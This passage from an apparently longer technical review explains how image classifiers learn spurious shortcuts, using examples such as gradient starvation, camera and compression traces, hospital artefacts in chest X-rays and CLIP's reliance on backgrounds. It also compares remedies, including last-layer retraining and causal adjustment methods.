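One mechanism behind this is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Take a classifier with two features x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and a label y of +1 or −1. Its margin m is positive when the answer is right and grows with its confidence:

```
m = y·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)
loss = log(1 + e^(−m))
push on w₂ from this example = y·x₂ / (1 + e^m)
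```

At the start, the margin m is 0 and the push on the second feature's weight is half of y·x₂. Once the first feature alone has raised the margin to 5, the push is 0.0067 times y·x₂, about 75 times weaker. The second feature still predicts the label as well as before, but the example now contributes almost nothing to learning it.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens whenever two features of unequal strength are coupled in a certain way, assuming two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

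The remedy proposed by Pezeshki and colleagues, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that no single feature can drive the margin very high. It raised accuracy on blond men, the rarest group in CelebA, from 40 to 83 per cent. In the test environment of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, though they used that environment to choose the settings. Training accuracy fell from 91 to 70 per cent, and some fall was inevitable because colour is the better predictor in training.

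In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a similar result for a network that is not approximately linear. An input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they match. The third entry equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining entries are noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples.

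Neither of the first two entries is informative about the label on its own, but the third is. The weights for the pair and for the third entry both grow geometrically, but those for the third entry have a head start of order √d. Once the third entry dominates the output, most examples have large margins and the pair's weights nearly stop growing. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases, accuracy tends to 100 per cent on examples where the third entry equals the label and to 0 per cent on the others. This happens even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the pair rule if there were no shortcut.

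The theorem applies only when exceptions are very rare. In simulations with d = 100 and more exceptions, the network eventually learned the pair rule, with some neurons handling the pair while others still handled the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had seen the same division in experiments. They also found that networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious one was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

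LaBonte and Muthukumar also give an idealised calculation for a single neuron, in which the weight for the true rule grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. With 5 per cent exceptions, as in Waterbirds, the rate is 0.28. With 1 per cent it is 0.09, so learning the rule would take roughly three times as long.

But longer training does not always solve the problem. Puli and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate equalled the label, another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. A linear classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy in training. On new data with the shortcut's relation to the label reversed, its accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training set.

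This happens because, when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the log loss converges towards the classifier with the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the large shortcut gives a margin of 1, while the stable coordinate needs a weight of 1. The shortcut fails on a tenth of the examples, but the classifier can memorise those from their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the exceptions are few enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise coordinates. They also show that a classifier with the same margin on every example would use only the stable feature, provided there are more examples than coordinates. They propose loss functions that penalise excessive margins.

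### Availability and predictiveness

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input, from its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label. The size of Puli's shortcut and the simplicity of Shah's linear feature are both examples of availability.

In an earlier study, *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) suggested that a feature's availability is partly fixed before training. They made images of shapes with various colours and textures, and tested how well a linear classifier could read each property from the upper layers of an untrained network. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these properties predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier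 to read before training.

Hermann and colleagues then varied availability and predictivity separately. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and the size of each object set how available its feature was. When both features were 90 per cent predictive, a standard image network (ResNet-18) relied more on the larger object. With a size ratio of 4, the network relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive. The researchers always compared the network with an ideal classifier for the same data, so the statistics of the training set cannot explain the excess reliance.

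They repeated the comparison on Waterbirds, keeping the bird 99 per cent predictive of the label while varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much more than it would have for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved this accuracy. A feature can also be available to a network without being visible to people, such as the traces a camera leaves in the pixels (*Invisible Shortcuts*, 2026).

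For wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, their theory describes how the two properties trade off. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a·μ, where a is the factor by which the feature is scaled up in the input and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ = 1.04. The less accurate feature therefore has more influence if its a is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this figure is a rough guide.

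The same theory implies that linear networks have no availability bias, but Puli's linear classifier had one. This is probably because the classifier was trained on a finite sample and could use hundreds of noise coordinates to memorise exceptions, whereas the theory averages over the whole distribution and includes only the two features.

Availability and predictivity are also harder to separate in a trained network than in the design of a dataset. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability from the network itself and finds that it rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label.

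### Is the fault in the representation or the classifier?

A network could fail on waterbirds on land because its representation contains nothing useful about the bird, or because the last layer, which turns the representation into a score by a weighted sum, gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the last layer is often to blame. Their method is short:

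1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set by logistic regression.

| | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
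| CelebA (blond hair) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the spurious feature is useful, so some loss is expected. The worst-group figures are close to those of group-robust training, which retrains the entire network to reduce the worst group's error and needs group labels for all the training data.

They also tested networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background scored 38 per cent on the worst group of ordinary test images but 94 per cent on the grey ones. These networks had first been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have learned about birds there. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining on stacked images like Shah's. When the digit agreed with the label in 95 or 99 per cent of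 training images, a new last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy achievable from the lower half of the picture. At 100 per cent, it still did well when the lower half showed clothing or another digit, but less well when it showed a car or truck.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same technique to compare representations. Ordinary training produced representations about as good as those from group-robust training, while the choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference.

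Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both sets from 0.05 to 1, and found significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The improvement therefore comes mainly from the balanced data, and balancing the data requires knowing which feature is spurious or finding a good proxy for it. On medical images, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can help the worst group but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

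### Encoding a feature and using it

Shah's and Kirichenko's experiments on stacked images measured different things, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. A network *uses* a feature if changing the feature changes the network's output. Shah and colleagues shuffled the vehicles and found that the networks did not use them. A representation can still *encode* a feature that the network does not use, meaning that a simple classifier can predict the feature from it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer and found that the representation encoded at least some information about the vehicles.

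A network can also use two features very unequally. Pezeshki and colleagues tested two Colored MNIST networks, an ordinary one and one trained with spectral decoupling, on images with the colour but no digit. Both scored 9.4 per cent, as expected of a network that follows colour when its correlation with the label is reversed. With the digits restored, the ordinary network scored 23.9 per cent and the one with spectral decoupling scored 67.2 per cent. The network with spectral decoupling still used colour but was less confident in it, so the shape could change the answer.

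Finding a feature encoded in a network is weak evidence that the network *learned* it. In another of Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, which used images of large letters built from small ones, a linear classifier identified the letters from a late layer of an untrained network with over 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. A feature's prominence in a representation can also mislead. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report several features at once. Even after the networks had learned all the features, those that were simpler or learned earlier tended to dominate the representation. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that teaching the harder feature first narrows this gap in prominence.

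If the representation does not encode the causal feature at all, a new last layer cannot help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tries to prevent this by training a network repeatedly, each time blocking the strongest directions in the weights from earlier rounds. In a test case with extreme simplicity bias, this made the network learn more complex features, but whether it works for larger networks is still unknown.

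## How common is the problem in real image collections and large pretrained models?

Nobody chose which features appear with which labels in photographs from the web or hospitals, so researchers first have to find out which associations exist. They then have to show that a network uses these associations rather than merely encoding them.

### Traces of cameras and compression

Every digital photograph carries faint traces of the camera that took it and the software that saved it. JPEG compression, for example, discards detail to make the file smaller. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in the representations of 47 pretrained image encoders. The encoders received only the pixels, not the file's record of camera settings.

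To measure *encoding*, Ramos and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict a setting from its representation. Accuracy was highest for vision-language encoders, which learn by matching images with captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does. With some of these, the classifier identified which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had over 80 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by guessing. Camera settings were harder to test, because people photograph birds with long lenses and a classifier could guess the lens from the bird. They therefore masked the central 95 per cent of each picture. With every vision-language encoder, the classifier still picked the right camera maker out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by guessing.

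To measure *interference*, they classified ImageNet pictures by their nearest neighbours in the representation, under two arrangements of the training pictures. In the helpful arrangement, the training pictures of the correct class, and no others, had the same compression as the test picture. In the harmful one, the pictures of all the other classes matched the test picture's compression and those of the correct class did not. The arrangements differ only in compression, so any difference in accuracy means that the compression trace affects the answer.

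For cameras, they took 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one from a smartphone and one from an older digital camera, and used the encoders to search for a photograph's partner. Some encoders found the partner almost every time when the other candidates came from the partner's type of camera, but success could fall below 85 per cent when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the original photograph.

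*Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by much the same team, argues that encoders pick up these traces because subjects and settings go together in the training data. It measures the association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when the association is perfect. For a table of counts with r rows, c columns and n images in total:

```
χ² = sum over cells of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count
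V  = √( χ² / (n · min(r − 1, c − 1)) )
```

The expected counts are what we would see if the variables were independent. In the earlier farmland and desert example, where 82 per cent of the animals on grass are cows, V is 0.64.

V between compression settings and class labels is 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000. Part of this is probably noise, because the standard formula gives a V slightly above 0 in a finite sample even when the variables are unrelated. For collections of these sizes, that baseline would be about 0.03 for ImageNet-1k and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k. Encoders trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more of the traces and showed more interference, but they were also trained on more images and more classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correlation.

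In a controlled experiment, the team defined 22 compression settings (11 quality levels, each with two ways of storing colour) and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise, which makes V roughly equal to p. By this measure, the natural correlation in ImageNet-1k is about as strong as if class determined the compression setting for at most one image in twenty.

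With p = 0, a standard network (ResNet-50) encoded compression about as well as chance, and less well than the same network trained on ordinary ImageNet. As p rose, encoding and interference both increased. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images compressed by the same class-based rule. The network also became better at encoding the camera maker and the amount of resizing, which had no part in the rule, so it seems to have learned to detect fine pixel-level traces in general.

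The same holds for images with captions. About 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a large web collection, come with a record of camera settings. The team sorted their captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings vary with topic. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team drew three subsets of 6.4 million images, with a V between topic and camera settings of 0.396, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.166, and trained networks on each with CLIP's objective. The strongest correlation consistently produced the most interference, and the weakest tended to produce the least. The results for encoding were less clear.

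These traces differ in their causal origin. A photographer uses a long lens because the subject is a football match, so focal length is closer to an effect of the subject. Compression more plausibly shares a cause with the subject, such as the website that published the picture.

*Invisible Shortcuts* tests two remedies. The first augments the training images with random colour changes, blur and conversion to grey. The second adds a linear layer on top of a trained encoder, which stays unchanged. A classifier is trained to predict the compression setting from the layer's output, while the layer is trained to prevent this and to keep its output close to the original representation.

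| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k | Accuracy | Compression read correctly (chance: 17%) | Interference from compression | Interference from camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 78.2% | 37.3% | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Augmentation | 77.3% | 30.7% | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Adversarial layer | 77.2% | 31.2% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Both | 76.5% | 24.7% | 0.3 points | 1.6 points |

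The adversarial layer was trained only against compression, but it also reduced interference from camera type and resizing, whereas earlier work on shortcuts such as watermarks had found that suppressing one amplified others. Each remedy lowered this network's accuracy by about a point, though the layer left accuracy unchanged or slightly higher for several large pretrained encoders. With both remedies, compression was still readable well above chance but barely affected the answers, so how well a trace can be read is a poor guide to the harm it does. Even without a remedy, the harm to this network was modest, given that compression conflicts with the correct class for every test picture in the harmful arrangement.

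Replacing photographs with generated images does not remove the traces. The team trained networks on Stable Diffusion images, all saved with the same compression settings, and found them about as sensitive to the traces as networks trained on real photographs. The generator probably reproduces traces present in its training data.

### Chest X-rays

In medical images, the association between source and label can be far stronger. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the study in which a network detected a metal token, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. Part of the difference came from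 the labels, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia receives a higher score than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined. Ranking those images by hospital alone gave 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained on one hospital's images. Its high combined score therefore came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

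A separate network could identify the source of over 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two hospitals. The images therefore contain information about which hospital they came from, but pneumonia networks may not use it. To test whether they do, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

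| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the researchers made the hospital more predictive of pneumonia, the network did better on images from the same hospitals and generally worse on images from elsewhere. Because they changed this association themselves, the result is good evidence that the network used it. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

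Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent).

The COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme case. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that many published detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so every systematic difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. They reproduced this setup by combining a repository of 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from journal figures and websites, with over 100,000 negative ones from the NIH.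 Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain's Valencia region.

They then edited images to find out what the networks used. Technicians mark the left or right side of the body on an X-ray, and the style of the marker differed between the collections. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these swaps had as large an effect as the marker swap on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. The marker result comes from a single pair of images, but it is direct evidence that the networks used the markers.

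Testing at another hospital will not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of hospitals. If men are infected more often everywhere, a detector can use sex as a clue and still pass an external test. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such detectors was probably rare or nonexistent.

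Better collections can avoid some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained networks to detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. It found both in COVIDx, an early open collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts.

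Performance can also drop within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from the same institution, with overlapping collection periods. The training images came from the first set. The network's AUC was 0.76 on that set and 0.67 on the second. The drop alone does not establish the cause, which could be a spurious feature or a change in the patients or the disease.

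### Backgrounds and CLIP

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picking the closest match. It can do this without training on the task, so it doesn't learn spurious correlations from a benchmark's training set, but the images and captions it was trained on also contain correlations. On Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that CLIP correctly classified 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent on land. For landbirds, accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent on land to 90.5 per cent on water. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto these backgrounds, so the drops in accuracy are evidence that CLIP uses the background.

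*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise to the part of the image that contained a spurious feature and left the object unchanged. For loggerhead turtles, noise in the background cut CLIP's accuracy from 84.6 to 30.8 per cent and a ResNet-50's from 96.9 to 23.1 per cent. These are selected examples, so they show how large the effect can be but not how large it usually is.

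*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset of unedited animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations. The researchers labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each of 45 kinds of animal, they kept photographs with the background on which one particular CLIP model did best ("easy") and the background on which it did worst ("hard"). The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent on grass, and its overall accuracy was 67.1 per cent on the easy photographs and 37.0 per cent on the hard ones.

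That gap is inflated because Wang and colleagues selected the photographs based on this model's failures. CLIP models that differed from it in both size and training data had gaps of 9 to 21 points. Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller gaps, but the selection also biases this comparison in their favour, because it was based on CLIP's weaknesses.

A more basic difficulty is that the two groups can differ in more than background, because nobody controlled where the animals were photographed. The easy flamingos are on water and the hard ones are in the sky, where a flamingo has a different outline. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that uses masks to isolate the object from its background. For two of the models, the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for the other. At least for these models, much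 of the gap must come from something other than the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, also doubt that backgrounds explain most of the errors. Their method divides a picture into regions of similar content, hides one region at a time from CLIP, and measures how much the picture's match with the predicted label drops. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential regions lay mainly outside the animal, which was true of 6.2 per cent of errors on the easy photographs and 7.3 per cent on the hard ones. Far more often, CLIP had confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

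CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points when Agarwal and colleagues changed the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. Accuracy fell little or not at all for three classes, but by more than 50 points for three others.

The two results are compatible if a background can change the answer without being the most influential part of the picture. Suppose the grass behind a jaguar tips a close decision towards "cheetah". The animal still contributes most to the match with "cheetah", so the method attributes the error to the animal, even though the model would have been right with a different background. The editing experiment, by contrast, may overstate the background's effect, because few objects appear in such a range of places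 and editing may damage the object. Any damage was probably slight, as people who rated the edited images in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object.

Conclusions drawn from heat maps need particular care. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical networks to answer questions about shapes on a grid, such as whether there is a red circle to the left of a blue pentagon. One network in each pair had to work out the positions, while the other could answer by matching colours and shapes. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish between the two.

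### Searching for unknown associations

These tests all began with a suspect, such as the background or a marker on an X-ray. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, present a method for finding associations that nobody has thought of. It has four steps:

1. Collect images that all show the same thing, such as a person, and have a captioning model describe each one.
2. Extract the items that the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "tie".
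3. Rank the images by how well the encoder under test matches them to a query, such as "person".
4. For each item, subtract its share among all the images from its share among the top-ranked ones.

Every image in FairFace, a collection of face photographs, fits the query "person" equally well. But in the top results from the encoder AIMv2, the share of images captioned "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher than in the whole collection. The difference was 16.9 points for "Asian man" and 12.3 for "smiling". Parent and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of faces, using AIMv2, SigLIP and several CLIP models. Of the 15 significant associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections.

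The authors prove that the captioning model's mistakes need not reverse the direction of an association. If the captioner mentions an item with probability α when it is present and β when it is absent, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked images as for the rest, which may not hold. Suppose 30 per cent of people smile both in the top-ranked images and overall, but the captioner notices 80 per cent of smiles in the top-ranked images, perhaps because they are sharper, and 60 per cent overall. The method would then report a difference of 6 points where none exists.

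Even a correctly measured difference does not show that the encoder responds to smiles, since people who smile may also face the camera more often. The paper has stronger evidence from another test, in which AIMv2 also favoured smiling faces for the query "good". Removing one direction from the representation with a standard technique brought their share back to normal, so information along that direction affected the ranking. That information could still include features that tend to accompany a smile.

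Many multimodal chat models process images with an encoder of this kind. Testing the encoder alone does not show how often these chat models answer incorrectly, because the language model may correct the encoder's errors or add its own.

### Do larger models and more varied data help?

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models rely less on backgrounds when they are larger or trained on carefully filtered data, but that more data alone does not help. The table shows some of their results, leaving out the model size and data set they used to select the photographs. The last column is calculated from their figures.

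| Model size | Training data (image–text pairs) | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Gap | Error rate on hard ÷ easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ViT-B/16) | OpenAI, 400 million | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Base | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| Base | Filtered, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.0 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
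| Large | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| Large | Filtered, 2 billion | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks with size and filtering. But the better models make fewer errors on both groups, and they still err about twice as often on the hard photographs. Measured by that ratio, scale makes the models more accurate but no less dependent on whatever separates the two groups.

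Other evidence also favours larger models. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 cases in which CLIP relied on something unexpected, including spurious visual features, text within the image and words with two meanings, such as "crane". Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from these distractors. CLIP was less affected by spurious features than linear classifiers were, but more affected by ambiguous words and text in images.

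Changing the model may not help much with classes that are difficult for most models. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much accuracy 89 models lost on each class when the usual spurious features were missing. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69. Shared training data or something about the images themselves could explain this.

A larger collection can even have stronger spurious correlations, as ImageNet-21k does for compression. Adding variety is more promising, but the benefit depends on what is added. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs together with other kinds of picture, then tested them on classes they had never seen in the test style. Training on more kinds of picture helped considerably, but the models still did worse than those that had seen similar examples. Clip art and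 paintings helped most with recognising sketches, while infographics and quick doodles did little or slightly lowered accuracy.

Models trained on some classes in the test style did worse on the remaining classes than models trained without that style. This may be because, when the training sketches show only some of the classes, sketch style becomes a spurious feature that predicts those classes.

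## What assumptions would let a single data set identify the causal features?

Since observational data alone do not determine which features are causal, a method that learns from a single dataset has to add assumptions. The simplest is that the dataset records every confounder. We can then average over the confounder, as in the farmland and desert example, which is back-door adjustment. For an image X, a label Y and a confounder C, the formula is:

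```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) · P(c)
```

Image datasets rarely record their confounders. *Prototype-Enhanced Multi-View Learning for Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification* (2026) deals with scans in which the device settings and the operator's technique may affect both the image and the diagnosis. Front-door adjustment can cope with an unrecorded confounder if the dataset contains a mediator M, a variable that carries the effect of X on Y. Suppose someone measures the nodule on each scan. The measurement can serve as M if the image affects the diagnosis only through it, if nothing confounds the image and the measurement, and if every non-causal route from the measurement to the diagnosis runs through the image. Then:

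```
P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)
P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x' P(y | m, x') · P(x')
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) · Σ_x' P(y | m, x') · P(x')
```

The second line is back-door adjustment again, with the image as the recorded confounder. It requires the probability of the diagnosis for every image x' paired with every measurement m, so the same image must sometimes give different measurements. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) explicitly assumes this, requiring each value of the mediator to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, whatever the value of X.

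### A network layer as the mediator

*Confounder Identification-free Causal Visual Feature Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) splits the network into a first part h and a second part f, and uses the intermediate features Z = h(X) as the mediator. The survey *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) describes other methods that also take the mediator from the network. This approach is attractive because it requires no data beyond images and labels.

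But h always gives the same features for the same image, so the formula requires combinations of images and features that never occur. In the bars example, if Z records whether there is a horizontal bar, the formula includes how often T follows an image that has no horizontal bar but whose Z value indicates one. Li and colleagues check in an appendix that each image can occur with its own features, but the formula also pairs each image with the features of other images.

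A better choice of h would not help. The bars example has three models with identical data but different effects of editing. In all three, a complete description of the bars meets the three conditions on the mediator, and a network can compute that description from the image. If the formula gave an answer, it would be the same for all three models because their data are identical, so it would be wrong for at least two of them.

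Li and colleagues choose to model the influence of another image x' on the prediction for x by updating the weights of f with one gradient step on x' and applying the updated f to h(x). They approximate the average over all x' by a single step along the average gradient of a sample, and train the network to do well after that step. They evaluated this on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy rose from 79.5 to 81.9 per cent with simple augmentation of the training images, and from 82.1 to 85.3 per cent with stronger augmentation. These gains are evidence for the training procedure, which resembles an existing technique called meta-learning, but they provide little evidence about front-door adjustment, because the derivation does not show that a gradient step on x' produces the required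 probability.

Researchers still use the approach, for instance in *Bridge* (2026), which aims to build models that work in unfamiliar domains. *Causal Inference via Style Transfer for Out-of-distribution Generalisation* (2022) acknowledges that the method falls back to ordinary training if the mediator captures some spurious features.

### Averaging over other images

The method of Mao and colleagues has a formula that looks like front-door adjustment, but they note that their representation R is not a true mediator. It stands in for the image and its causal part. They had shown that P(Y | do(X)) is not identifiable from images and labels alone, and their Theorem 1 identifies it under three further assumptions:

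1. *Decomposition.* Each image consists of causal factors Z and spurious factors W. W contains low-level signals such as patches of blue water or feather texture, and a hidden variable may confound it with the label. Z is a function of W, such as "waterbird shape", and is what the labeller uses.
2. *Sufficient representation.* Images with different causal factors have different representations, so R loses nothing about Z.
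3. *Selective prediction.* A second network predicts the label from the representation r of one image x = (z, w) and from another image x' = (z', w'). Its prediction equals P(y | z, w'), the true labelling probability for the causal factors of the first image and the spurious factors of the second.

The derivation takes six steps. P̂ marks a probability that a network computes.

```
P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(z, w))                             (1)
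             = P(y | do(z))                                (2)
             = Σ_w' P(y | z, w') · P(w')                   (3)
             = Σ_z',w' P(y | z, w') · P(z', w')            (4)
             = Σ_x' P̂(y | r, x') · P(x')                   (5)
             = Σ_r P̂(r | x) · Σ_x' P̂(y | r, x') · P(x')    (6)
```

Line 1 uses the first assumption to split the image into Z and W. Line 2 drops w because W affects the label only through Z, which we have already set. Line 3 applies back-door adjustment, which is valid because the only confounding between Z and the label runs through W, and W is visible in the image. Line 4 introduces z', which changes nothing because P(y | z, w') does not depend on it. A pair (z', w') is another image x', so in line 5 the second and third assumptions let us replace the true probability with the network's prediction. Line 6 averages over r because the encoder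 may be random.

In the bars example, the result depends on the first assumption. If Z is the horizontal bar and W the vertical one, line 3 gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25 without a horizontal bar and 0.75 with one, as the editing experiment would. If we swap the roles and use the same data, line 3 gives 0.35 without a vertical bar and 0.65 with one, so the vertical bar looks like a cause. We can therefore use the theorem to calculate an effect once we know which part of the image is causal, but we can't use it to find that part.

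In practice, the design of the network decides what counts as Z and what counts as W. The procedure is:

1. Compute a representation r of each training image, using either a pretrained network or a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses images into a short code from which it can reconstruct them.
2. Pair each training image with a random image x' from the same class, and cut x' into patches. This destroys the overall shape but keeps colour, texture and background.
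3. Train a small network to predict the label from r and the patches.
4. For a new image, draw 10 representations and, for each, 256 training images of any class. Average the predictions and choose the most probable label.

Mao and colleagues expect the small network to learn local features from the patches. Learning them again from r would not reduce the training error further, so r should contribute mainly the shape. The method thus benefits from gradient starvation. The averaging in step 4 then cancels the patches' influence, because they no longer come from the image under test.

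| | Colored MNIST, same source | Colored MNIST, changed colours | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 99.5% | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 87.3% | 18.5% | – |
| Group-robust training | – | – | 76.9% |
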